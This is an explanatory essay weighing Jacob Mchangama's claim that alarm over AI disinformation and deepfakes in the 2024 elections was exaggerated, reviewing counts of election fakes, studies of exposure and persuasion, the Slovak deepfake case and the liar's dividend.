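# Jacob Mchangama's case that fears of AI disinformation in the 2024 elections were exaggerated

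## The warnings of 2024 and Mchangama's answer

About two billion people could vote in 2024, in more than 60 countries with roughly half of the world's population. India, the United States, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union held elections. It was the first large election year since generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, reached the general public. Many officials, researchers and news outlets warned that people would use it to deceive voters on a larger scale than in any earlier campaign. Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer who founded and directs The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, called this alarm an "elite panic". He argued that the laws it inspired would hurt democracy more than AI fakes would.

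That position combines a factual claim, that AI fakes had little effect on the 2024 elections, with a policy claim, that governments should not restrict speech to stop the fakes. One can accept either claim and reject the other. The debate was still going in October 2026, when The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled the talk of 2024 as the "first AI election" and gave much the same warning about the American midterms.

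Both sides use several of the same terms. A deepfake is a realistic audio clip, image or video, made or altered with AI, that depicts someone saying or doing something they did not. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it, and disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. The European Commission's definition of disinformation also includes falsehoods that people spread for economic or political gain, and it requires that the content may cause public harm. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort, often by a state, to sway opinion in a target population. People ran such operations long before generative AI, so much of the dispute is about how much AI adds to them.

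### The case for alarm

Many of the warnings began with the point that AI had made disinformation easier and cheaper to produce. Forging a recording used to take editing skill, and deceiving foreign voters took a command of their language. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler, in *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, explain how AI tools lowered both barriers. The tools also made networks of fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot, and they can fill an invented news site with harmless articles so that the one deceptive story among them looks respectable. Clumsy, ungrammatical sentences had often exposed older bots, according to Scientific American's *How AI Bots Could Sabotage 2024 Elections around the World*. The magazine reported a forecast that AI disinformation would target voters almost daily in more than 50 countries.

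Other warnings concerned how realistic AI fakes had become. Elaine Kamarck of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a Council on Foreign Relations forum that anybody could now use deepfake technology and that it was hard to detect what was fake. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), from the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, said that both digitally literate people and detection software were finding it harder to tell AI content from human content. It added that labels were unlikely to solve the problem, because a fabricated campaign video can stir up viewers even when it carries a warning.

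Election officials worried most directly about timing, because a fake that appears the evening before a vote, unlike one that appears a month earlier, leaves its victim and the press no time to expose it. Věra Jourová, then the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, expected fakes in the last days or even hours before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Her examples, reported by European Newsroom, were invented news that the Parliament would ban traditional cars or send Europeans to war in Ukraine. With two days of the campaign left, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau, KNAB, told voters to be especially critical of scandalous recordings of candidates.

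There was a precedent in Slovakia, where a probable deepfake spread shortly before the 2023 election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The Wilson Center's *The European Parliament Elections Will Serve as a Litmus Test* says it spread the night before polling. Šimečka's party lost, though nobody has established that the recording was the reason. Jourová likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb" in her best-known remark, which Carr and Köhler trace to the Financial Times of 28 February 2024. The comparison fits a single fake at the worst moment, as in Slovakia, better than a steady flood of bad content.

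Targeting made false claims even harder to rebut. The World Economic Forum expected people to tailor falsehoods to particular groups, such as minority communities, and spread them on messaging services like WhatsApp, where outsiders see little. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that his greatest concern was "one-on-one interactive disinformation" in the run-up to the 2024 election. If a chatbot argues privately with one voter at a time, other people have no public message to answer.

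Meanwhile, defences against disinformation had weakened. Fortune (2023) reported that X, Meta and YouTube had laid off thousands of employees and contractors since 2020, some of them content moderators. Kate Starbird, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, thought this could make 2024 worse than 2020. Some of the academics who had tracked earlier campaigns were also becoming less involved. Alex Stamos, former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said a congressional investigation had cost Stanford nearly seven figures in legal fees and had discouraged a study of the 2024 election, according to Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks*.

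The phrase Mchangama quoted most often came from Darrell West, also of Brookings, who spoke of a "perfect storm of disinformation". Mchangama presents it as a remark about influence campaigns combined with AI, but West's point in the original New York Times article was broader. Hsu and Myers (2024), in *Elections and Disinformation Are Colliding Like Never Before in 2024*, quote him as saying that almost every democracy was under stress "independent of technology", and that disinformation on top of this created many opportunities for mischief. The reporters mention AI a few lines earlier, but West's warning does not depend on it. Kamarck used the same image at the Council on Foreign Relations, but she was referring to deepfakes.

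### From UnHerd to the book

Mchangama first answered the warnings on 15 January 2024, as the Davos meeting opened, with *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* in the British magazine UnHerd. He described elite panic as a recurring pattern. Whenever a new technology widens the public sphere, the "traditional gatekeepers" (roughly, the officials, experts and established media who used to decide what the public heard) fret about giving ordinary people unmediated access to information. He counted three waves of panic in the digital age. The first began with the belief that Russian disinformation on social media had contributed decisively to Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The second was about the Covid-19 "infodemic", the surge of false claims about the virus and vaccines, and the third was about AI-powered lies.

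The article opens by saying that the World Economic Forum's experts consider AI-powered lies "the gravest threat to humanity", which is not quite what they said. In September and October 2023, the Forum asked 1,490 experts to score the severity of 34 global risks from 1 to 7. "Misinformation and disinformation" ranked first over a two-year horizon, with an average score of 4.7, but fifth over ten years, behind extreme weather and three other environmental risks. That category covered false information of every origin, deliberate or not. AI-generated falsehood was an option in a separate question, which asked respondents to pick up to five risks likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Fifty-three percent chose AI-generated falsehood, and 66 percent chose extreme weather.

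So the UnHerd phrase combines the first-place ranking from one question with the mention of AI from another, and it drops the two-year limit. It also makes the threat sound greater than the survey did, which defined a global risk as an event that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. In fairness to Mchangama, the Forum's publicity encouraged this kind of reading. A World Economic Forum summary called manipulated and falsified information "the most severe short-term risk the world faces". The article also puts "tech-enabled Armageddon" in quotation marks in a sentence about Davos, so readers could mistake the phrase for the Forum's own. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) attributes it to a different writer, in 2023.

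Two other parts of the World Economic Forum's report complicate the picture of a panicking elite. The Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders about the biggest threats to their own countries, and most were less alarmed about false information. It ranked first in India, but sixth in the United States, eighth in the European Union, eleventh in the United Kingdom and Mexico, eighteenth in Indonesia and twenty-second in South Africa. The Forum also warned at some length about censorship. Its analysts feared that governments would gain the power to decide what counts as true, and they cited the case of India, where Twitter and YouTube removed links to a BBC documentary. Mchangama makes much the same point in UnHerd but doesn't mention that the Forum had made it too.

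In his next piece, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, Mchangama offered Taiwan as a model for European governments, which he accused of "illiberal measures" such as bans on foreign media outlets. Taiwan had held its presidential election in January 2024 under heavy pressure from Chinese disinformation and, he wrote, with minimal efforts to censor public debate.

In a phone interview in late August, Mchangama told the journalist Ashley Rindsberg that a lot of the research on misinformation and disinformation is "shoddy" and overstates their direct harm to democracy. He said people who overestimate that harm treat falsehood as if a hypodermic needle injected it into a society's veins, when most of it is diffuse and ineffective. Media scholars use the needle as shorthand for the idea that a message directly affects everyone who receives it, and in much the same way. The rival "limited effects"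 view is that people filter messages through their existing beliefs and loyalties, so most attempts at persuasion fail or only confirm what the audience already thought. Mchangama is closer to this view. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article on the Slovak case, repeats one complaint from the view's critics, that scholars in this tradition have defined effects so narrowly that the results were bound to look marginal.

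In the interview, Mchangama granted that there were examples of AI-generated disinformation, but he went too far in saying that there had never been "a coordinated campaign or attempt to disrupt these elections", as far as anyone knew. Microsoft had by then described a China-based operation that spread deepfake videos around Taiwan's January vote. Carr and Köhler recount that this was the first case Microsoft had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. Mchangama's own essay on Taiwan starts from China's "aggressive disinformation campaigns". Perhaps he meant that no campaign had been large enough to disrupt a vote, which is much easier to defend.

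As the American election approached, California passed two laws against deceptive election content, and Mchangama attacked them as products of "exaggerated fears of AI disinformation". He wrote that the extent and impact of disinformation had so far typically been much smaller than the alarmist scenarios assumed. He also cited an MIT study in which people could frequently recognise deepfakes, and inferred that this was why widely shared fakes of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump had "failed to convince anyone they were real". The study's finding still allows for many people who cannot spot a fake, so "anyone" is too strong.

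Mchangama made his fullest case in *The Future of Free Speech*, a 2026 book written with Jeff Kosseff, who is a legal fellow at the think tank of the same name and also wrote *Liar in a Crowded Theater*. According to the think tank's announcement, the book argues that the world is in a "free speech recession" and that democracies that adopt vague speech controls rarely confine them to their original targets (The Future of Free Speech, 2026). Mchangama and Kosseff recommend transparency, decentralisation, legal safeguards and counterspeech, which is answering false or harmful speech with rebuttal, fact-checking or satire instead of removing it.

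In January 2024 Mchangama was making a forecast about the year ahead. Later, in *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"*, the excerpt that Reason published, he and Kosseff conclude that "neither fake news nor foreign interference subverted the will of the people" in the European, French and British votes of that summer. They also cite the European elections of 2019. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, warned before those elections that the risk of interference and manipulation had never been higher. Afterwards the Commission reported that it had identified no widespread disinformation campaign.

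### The argument in five premises

Mchangama never sets the case out as a formal argument, but across these texts it comes to this:

1. New communications media repeatedly alarm the people who used to control access to the public.
2. False content is a modest share of what people see online, and it reaches mainly committed partisans.
3. It therefore rarely changes votes.
4. Governments and politicians are themselves major sources of falsehood.
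5. Authorities end up using laws against falsehood on lawful speech.

The conclusion is that restricting speech to protect elections does more damage than the falsehoods it is meant to stop.

Past alarms are a reason to discount a new one, as the 2019 episode suggests, but the new one may still be true, since gatekeepers can be right even when they have a motive to exaggerate. The term "gatekeeper" also fits some of the people who gave the warnings better than others. Jourová held high office and spoke for an institution with powers over online platforms. Altman was telling Congress about the dangers of his own company's product, and is hard to see as a traditional gatekeeper anxious about losing an audience.

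Mchangama's case depends more on whether exposure to false content changes votes. In UnHerd he cites "several studies" as evidence that the share of false content is modest, and he describes the people most likely to believe and spread conspiracy theories as a small group of hyper-partisans who distrust institutions and the media. If these people make up most of the audience for false content, it mostly reaches voters who had already made up their minds. But his one concrete example, a study that traced 65 percent of online vaccine misinformation to 12 people, is about who produces false content. It is little evidence of who sees it, since 12 prolific accounts could have a very large audience.

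A low average share of false content is good evidence against the flood that many people predicted, but much weaker evidence against Jourová's scenario of one convincing recording on the eve of a close vote. Such a recording would barely affect the average for a year's worth of online content, and it would need to sway only a few thousand people. Premise 3 can still be true because it includes the word "rarely", but testing it requires looking at particular elections as well as averages.

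Mchangama agrees with Hsu and Myers that politicians lie. Hsu and Myers list autocratic governments among the biggest sources of election disinformation, and they quote researchers who saw conspiracy theories taking root "amongst the political elite". They see this as part of the danger, while Mchangama concludes from it that a law against falsehood would let people with falsehoods of their own to protect define what is true.

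His evidence that such laws end up restricting lawful speech comes mostly from what governments did in the first two waves. He writes in UnHerd that governments around the world passed 91 laws against false or misleading information between 2016 and 2022, and that these led to the arrest of journalists and others who had questioned official policy. This part of his case does not depend on how well AI fakes work, because a badly drafted law could put a journalist in prison even if a deepfake had swung an election.

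This does not mean that every such law does more harm than good. Mchangama calls it "undeniable" in UnHerd that lies, propaganda and conspiracy theories thrive online and can cause real-world harm, and he repeats in the California article that deepfakes can have "real-life effects". His conclusion therefore depends on weighing the harm of disinformation against the harm of the law, and it could be different for a law that jails people over "fake news" than for one that only requires a label on a synthetic campaign video.

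## The evidence on whether AI fakes affected the 2024 elections

Researchers have fairly good counts of the AI fakes of 2024, but they know less about who believed them and very little about whether they changed anyone's vote. Mchangama and Kosseff rely mainly on European monitoring of that summer's elections and on American research into Russian trolls, though the counts that best support their argument came from other researchers.

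### How many fakes circulated

The most direct evidence Mchangama cites is a September 2024 study of the British, French and European Parliament elections by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Reason excerpt quotes its finding of "no clear evidence" that AI threats had any impact on "large-scale voter attitudes or election results". The study identified only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, and 11 in the European and French campaigns combined, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*.

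Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, explains that CETaS monitored open-source literature on uses of AI during the British campaign, and most of the incidents it describes come from news reports. This method works reasonably well for fakes that went viral but poorly for any that stayed inside private WhatsApp groups. The totals also depend on what each study counts. *France*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), has a total in the teens, like CETaS's count. It lists 14 AI cases in France alone, drawn from 482 news articles, but it covers January to mid-July and includes parody.

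Mchangama and Kosseff also write that EDMO, the EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, "concluded" that "no major last-minute disinformation-related incidents have been detected". The quotation comes from *EU Elections 2024*, a blog post by Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking. The post carries a notice that its views are not necessarily EDMO's. The excerpt also attributes to EDMO the post's line about keeping Europe's information space "clean and monitored all the time", and likens it to the language of a medieval inquisitor. That is unfair to EDMO. Attributing the finding about last-minute incidents to EDMO does little harm, because EDMO made the same finding in its own assessment of the system that fact-checkers used to alert platforms during the campaign.

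That finding covers only the last days before the vote, though, and EDMO's fact-checkers found plenty of disinformation before then. In EDMO's *Final Report Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), the share of fact-checking articles about the EU rises from 5 percent in January to 15 percent in May, the highest since the count began a year earlier. (This measures what fact-checkers wrote about, not what voters saw.) Russian operations were still running, including Doppelgänger, which publishes false articles made to look like Western news, and a network of copycat websites called Pravda. In Italy a false story claimed that low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU. EDMO's main findings mention AI only in connection with OpenAI's disclosure that state actors had used its tools in covert campaigns, "apparently without much benefit".

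Canetta thinks the readiness of institutions, platforms and fact-checkers may have deterred attackers from a last-minute attempt. If so, the people Mchangama accuses of panicking deserve some credit for the quiet end of the campaign, but one election can't show whether Canetta is right. EDMO also pointed out that, without a major incident, nobody could judge how well the alert system would handle one. For the same reason, the European election didn't test Jourová's fear of a fake on the eve of the vote.

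Several counts that Mchangama doesn't cite also support his case. In Denmark, consultants working for the government searched Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok from 5 May to 9 June 2024. They covered the pages of 2,198 politicians and 484 media outlets, along with posts that mentioned the election or its candidates, and looked for words such as "fake", "deepfake" and "AI-generated". *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater* (2025), the digital ministry's report on the search, gives 3,517 posts, videos and comments in which users called something fake or discussed fakes. The consultants found five political deepfakes among them, and 14 "cheapfakes", which people make with simple editing and no AI.

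Even five overstates the problem, because Danish parties or their leaders had openly published two of the videos in April, before the search period began. The other three showed foreign politicians and circulated as contributions to a debate about deepfakes. But the search could find only fakes that somebody had called fake, so it would have missed a deepfake that fooled everyone who saw it. The ministry acknowledges that the search relied on users in this way and could not give a complete picture.

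Casero-Ripollés and two colleagues (2025) arrived at the lowest figure. According to the Brandt School's *Why the AI Election Panic Is Missing the Real Threat*, they found that AI-generated content made up about 1.1 percent of verified disinformation in the European Parliament election. Most of the rest was ordinary fabrication, or real material taken out of context, about emotive subjects such as migration. The figure covers only falsehoods that fact-checkers chose to check, and any AI image they debunked without recognising it as AI would count among the other 98.9 percent. Still, they would have to have missed an enormous number of AI fakes for the true share to be large.

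The broadest review is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in a database of elections around the world kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan originally wrote that most of the AI use was non-deceptive, then corrected this to half. The deceptive half includes four financial scams that had little to do with politics.

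They then estimated that making a similar fake without AI, for example by using a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Their best-known example is the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI content in the misinformation it documented about the American election.

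This is strong evidence that AI added little to the individual fakes people know about. It is weaker evidence about scale, because a few hundred dollars is little to pay for one recording but adds up over ten thousand different messages. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part of an influence operation has always been getting people to see falsehoods, not making them, and that AI doesn't make distribution cheaper. They also acknowledge that 78 is a surprisingly low number for the whole world, and could mean either that there were few deepfakes or that the database is missing many. A German Marshall Fund list that started in September 2023 has 133.

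The European studies that Mchangama and Kosseff cite predate the American presidential election. A later CETaS report, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the American election.

### Who saw them, and who believed them

Mchangama's claim that 12 people were behind 65 percent of online vaccine misinformation comes from *Disinformation Dozen*, a March 2021 campaign report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Anti-Vax Watch. The report attributes "up to" 65 percent of a sample of anti-vaccine content to 12 individuals or organisations. People had shared or posted the sampled material more than 812,000 times on Facebook and Twitter over about six weeks. The figure therefore covers only a sample from two platforms, and anti-vaccine content is not quite the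 same as misinformation. John Gregory, who had catalogued 34 large Facebook pages that spread vaccine falsehoods, agreed in WBUR's *Vaccine misinformation and a look inside the disinformation dozen* (2021) that the 12 were among the most prolific sources, but said that they were "not alone".

Facebook rejected the figure. In August 2021 Monika Bickert, its vice-president for content policy, wrote that the report had analysed only 483 pieces of content from 30 groups, and that the 12 accounted for about 0.05 percent of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. Both figures could be right, since Facebook's total included accurate posts about vaccines. Facebook's figure would have supported Mchangama's case better because it measures what people saw, although the company was defending itself and neither figure concerns elections or AI.

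Mchangama and Kosseff cite, for a different reason, a study that gives far better evidence that false content reaches mainly committed partisans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. The Internet Research Agency was the Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as Americans. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to its posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

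The MIT study that Mchangama used against California's laws tested whether people can recognise a deepfake when they see one. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 people, mostly using real and fabricated speeches by Biden and Trump. In one experiment, participants who were asked whether a video was fabricated correctly identified 83 percent of the deepfakes voiced by an actor and 72 percent of those with a computer-generated voice, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Mchangama's statement that people can "frequently" tell is a fair description of those results.

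People scrolling through a feed aren't usually asked whether a clip is real. In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. Deepfake videos with sound aroused suspicion 32 percent of the time. Fabricated audio alone, the format of the 2023 Slovak fake, did so 13 percent of the time, hardly more than the 9 percent for genuine audio. The researchers made their fakes with 2023 tools and used two of the most familiar voices in the world, so a local candidate might be easier to imitate.

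People can fail to spot a fake without changing their vote because of it. Groh and colleagues mention earlier research in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician persuaded people no more than the same words in writing. This finding supports Mchangama's case more than the detection rates do.

Some people also dismissed real content as fake. The Danish researchers found 69 cases of users accusing news outlets of spreading fake news or deepfakes and 20 of users accusing politicians of the same, although they warn that some of this was sarcasm or plain political abuse. One target was a genuine campaign video that the politician Villy Søvndal had filmed in the Arctic. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked AI-generated, so people wrongly claimed he did not exist. Stockwell says exaggerated talk of AI threats helped such theories spread. AI fakes therefore do harm that counting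 them misses, but the role of exaggerated warnings supports Mchangama's complaint about the alarm.

### Whether they changed votes

Eady and colleagues tried to measure whether Russian trolls changed votes in 2016. They compared people's preference between Hillary Clinton and Trump in April 2016 with their eventual vote, and found that those with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved further towards Trump. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

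That interval is more informative than the statement that the researchers found "no evidence" of a meaningful relationship, because it also shows how large an effect they could have missed. Although 0.78 is almost exactly Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points), this doesn't mean that the trolls may have won him the state, because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter and a shift of that size among its users would have been much smaller across the electorate. Clinton would also have needed other states to win the election.

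As evidence about AI fakes in 2024, however, the study has serious gaps. It covers one platform in 2016, and the researchers could not assess the effect of images and videos, the form most deepfakes take. They did not run an experiment, so they decline to call their estimates causal. Most of the exposure was among voters who already favoured Trump, and the researchers warn that the result might have been different if the posts had reached other people. The study also does not cover the well-timed release of hacked documents.

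Nobody has done even this much for the fakes of 2024. CETaS judged their impact indirectly. Stockwell gives two main reasons for its conclusion: AI content was scarce compared with misleading statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Both are good reasons to expect a small effect, but neither is a measurement of how people voted. Simon and Altay reach a similar conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, relying heavily on the argument that it is hard to persuade large numbers of people of anything.

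"No clear evidence of impact" can mean that researchers used methods that would have detected an effect and found none, or that they had no way to detect one. The second can easily happen, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 50.2 percent to 49.8 in an election with two million voters. The night before the election, a fake recording of A persuades 10,000 of A's supporters, half a percent of all voters, to switch to B. B then wins by 50.3 percent to 49.7.

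Suppose that pollsters surveyed about 1,070 people the day before the recording appeared and another 1,070 the day after. Each poll would have a margin of error of about three points. The margin for the change between them would be about 4.2 points, because both polls contain errors, so they could not reliably detect a half-point drop in A's support. Reducing that margin to half a point would require roughly 77,000 people per poll, and a good chance of detecting the drop would require about twice that many. Even then, the pollsters could not tell whether the recording or some other news had caused the drop.

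Half a point is a realistic size for such an effect. The Brandt School article describes a field experiment by Hager (2019) in the 2016 Berlin state election, in which a party's online adverts were shown about 17 million times and raised its vote share by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. Most fakes surely work less well than a paid campaign. Researchers can measure an advert's effect by choosing who sees it and comparing them with people who don't, but it would be unethical to do the same with a forged recording on the eve of a real election.

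The studies support Mchangama's claims to different degrees, but none of this is evidence that a fake swung a close race in 2024. A large number of AI fakes would have been hard to miss, and people who looked for them through news reports, fact-checks and searches of social media all found few. That AI fakes were not widespread is about as well established as anything in this debate. They also probably caused no large swing in the European elections that CETaS studied, given how few there were and who consumed them. No study of 2024 could have established the much stronger claim that they had no effect. Mchangama and Kosseff write that fake news did not subvert the will of the people. The evidence supports this well if they mean that nobody has shown that fakes decided a European result that summer, but less well if they mean that fakes moved no votes that mattered.

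Stockwell called the lack of evidence reassuring but warned against complacency, and he wanted researchers to have better access to the platforms' data, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*. The lack of evidence from 2024 may also be less reassuring now. In a later analysis of elections in 2025, CETaS said AI tools had evolved rapidly, and it reported attempts to reduce turnout as well as more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk.

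## How disinformation researchers respond

Disinformation researchers have mostly debated Mchangama's thesis without naming him. They disagree about whether the alarm over AI and elections was exaggerated, and some who share his view of the fakes do not draw his conclusion about the law.

### Researchers who largely agree

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, makes the fullest academic case for Mchangama's factual claim. Simon and Altay had taken a similar position in 2023, before the elections, so their view was not simply hindsight.

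Researchers who agree with Mchangama point out that professional campaigns have little effect on voters for the money they spend. Candidates and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle. Yet Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign advertising and personal contact, and estimated that the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. These researchers infer that if so much campaigning barely affects voters, a stranger's deepfake probably won't either.

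The comparison is imperfect because adverts mostly repeat what voters already know about a candidate, while a forged recording of someone plotting fraud would be news to everyone who believed it. Still, a fake has to be seen and believed before it can change a vote, and Simon and Altay think AI does little to help with either. People have limited attention and get most of their political news from a few sources they trust. A grainy phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an unknown account. People who want false stories already have plenty, so a larger supply won't necessarily lead anyone to consume more.

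Disinformation researchers are also sceptical about the threat from tailored falsehoods, which worried the World Economic Forum. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages from OpenAI's GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made no statistically detectable difference.

The review also partly fills a gap in the European counts, which could not include private messages. Garimella and Chauchard (2024) analysed two million WhatsApp messages from India and identified 1,858 that had gone viral. Fewer than two dozen of those, about 1 percent, contained AI-generated content.

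Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the elections but not subtler ones, and they limit their argument to broadly democratic countries. They warn, as Mchangama does, that sweeping rules against AI falsehoods could restrict legitimate speech. But they write that overreacting to the risks of AI may well do less harm in the long run than underreacting. Mchangama's conclusion holds only if overreacting does more harm, at least when the reaction is a law.

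Simon and Altay also disagree with Mchangama about what caused the alarm. He blames gatekeepers who fear losing control of public debate, while they list several causes, including technology companies that gain from making their products sound powerful, and journalists and activists who have seen digital tools used against democracy in their own countries. Their explanation fits the evidence better because it accounts for Sam Altman's warning to Congress, which Mchangama's elite-panic theory doesn't easily explain, and doesn't assume that everyone who worried had a selfish reason.

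### Two articles in one issue of Nature

The argument about AI fakes is part of an older one about misinformation in general. In June 2024, the journal Nature published two articles in the same issue that seemed to contradict each other. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, argued that public debate overstates how much false content people see and how much it affects them. A commentary by Ullrich Ecker and six colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

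Budak and colleagues argue largely that figures on misinformation are reported without the totals needed to put them in proportion. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press repeated the number widely. Far fewer people noticed the estimate that those posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy websites accounted for between 0.1 and 4.4 percent of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Americans, meanwhile, guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

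Budak and colleagues support Mchangama's claim about low exposure better than anything he cites in UnHerd. But they want platforms held accountable for exposure among the small group of heavy consumers, where they think real-world harm is most likely. They also warn that the problem may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is little data.

In December 2024, Ecker, Tay and colleagues argued at greater length, in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, that misinformation is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026) reply in *Misinformation is a symptom* that misinformation shapes the particular form a false belief takes but does not necessarily cause people's behaviour. For example, someone who distrusts doctors may pick up the claim that vaccines cause autism,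 but would probably have refused the vaccine anyway.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as misinformation. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, point out that exposure looks low if the term means false claims from clickbait sites, and much higher if it includes hyperpartisan material from mainstream outlets. Budak and colleagues partly concede this. Most of the studies they review classify whole websites as trustworthy or not, which misses false articles on trustworthy sites and wrongly counts true ones on untrustworthy sites.

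Jennifer Allen and David Rand found that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination increased Americans' reluctance to get a Covid vaccine nearly 50 times as much as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Much of that coverage came from reputable papers such as the Chicago Tribune, they write in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*.

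One can accept all of this and still think the warnings about AI were exaggerated. If the most harmful misinformation consists of slanted headlines and politicians' speeches, deepfakes are a small part of the problem. The broad definition of misinformation also strengthens Mchangama's objection to laws against falsehood, because a law that covered the most harmful kinds would have to apply to newspapers such as the Chicago Tribune.

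### Harm that does not show up in votes

Some researchers object that counting changed votes is too narrow a test. Their strongest example is the fake recording of Michal Šimečka that spread before Slovakia's 2023 election. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, date it to two days before the vote, slightly earlier than the Wilson Center does. The recording came out during the legal "silence period", when Slovak media are barred from discussing campaign developments. The restriction made the fake harder to rebut, which supports Mchangama's preference for counterspeech.

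De Nadal and Jančárik reject the popular story that the deepfake swung Slovakia's election. Šimečka led in the exit polls and lost to Robert Fico, but many of Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and won't talk to them, so the polls probably understated his vote. Pro-Kremlin websites had been operating in Slovakia since at least 2010. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation.

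The fake recording could do harm without changing any votes. A recording of a politician discussing fraud confirms the beliefs of people who already think elections are rigged. Other prominent politicians shared it, which gave it more authority than an anonymous account could. It also seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, where researchers have trouble measuring reach. De Nadal and Jančárik therefore criticise both the alarm about deepfakes and the habit of dismissing them because few people consume misinformation. They share Mchangama's fear that alarmist laws could restrict political debate, but they welcome efforts to legislate against AI-related harms.

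The other harm that vote counts don't measure is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018. The best-known example came in August 2024, when Donald Trump wrote that nobody had met Kamala Harris's plane at her rally in a Detroit aircraft hangar and that "she 'A.I.'d' it". Thousands of people had attended, as NPR (2024) reported, including one of its own journalists. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, ran the disputed photograph of the crowd through two detection models and found no sign of AI or manipulation.

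Senator Bernie Sanders thought Trump was preparing to call the election stolen if he lost. Trump won, so nobody found out whether the claim would have helped him do that. It is also unclear how many people believed it. Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that it probably resonated with people who already thought the Democrats had stolen the 2020 election.

There is experimental evidence that politicians can keep support by calling real scandals fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was fake. In one of their five studies, described in their Brookings commentary *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year* (2024), 44 percent of people who read only about the scandal said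 they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read the false denial.

That large effect appeared when people read about the scandal. When they watched a video of it, claiming it was fake mostly didn't help the politician. The evidence is therefore strongest for text, where AI matters least, since a politician can call a newspaper article "fake news" whether or not deepfakes exist. But the experiments ended in 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, and Schiff and colleagues suspect that the excuse will become more effective as people learn what the tools can do. They also found some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the benefit.

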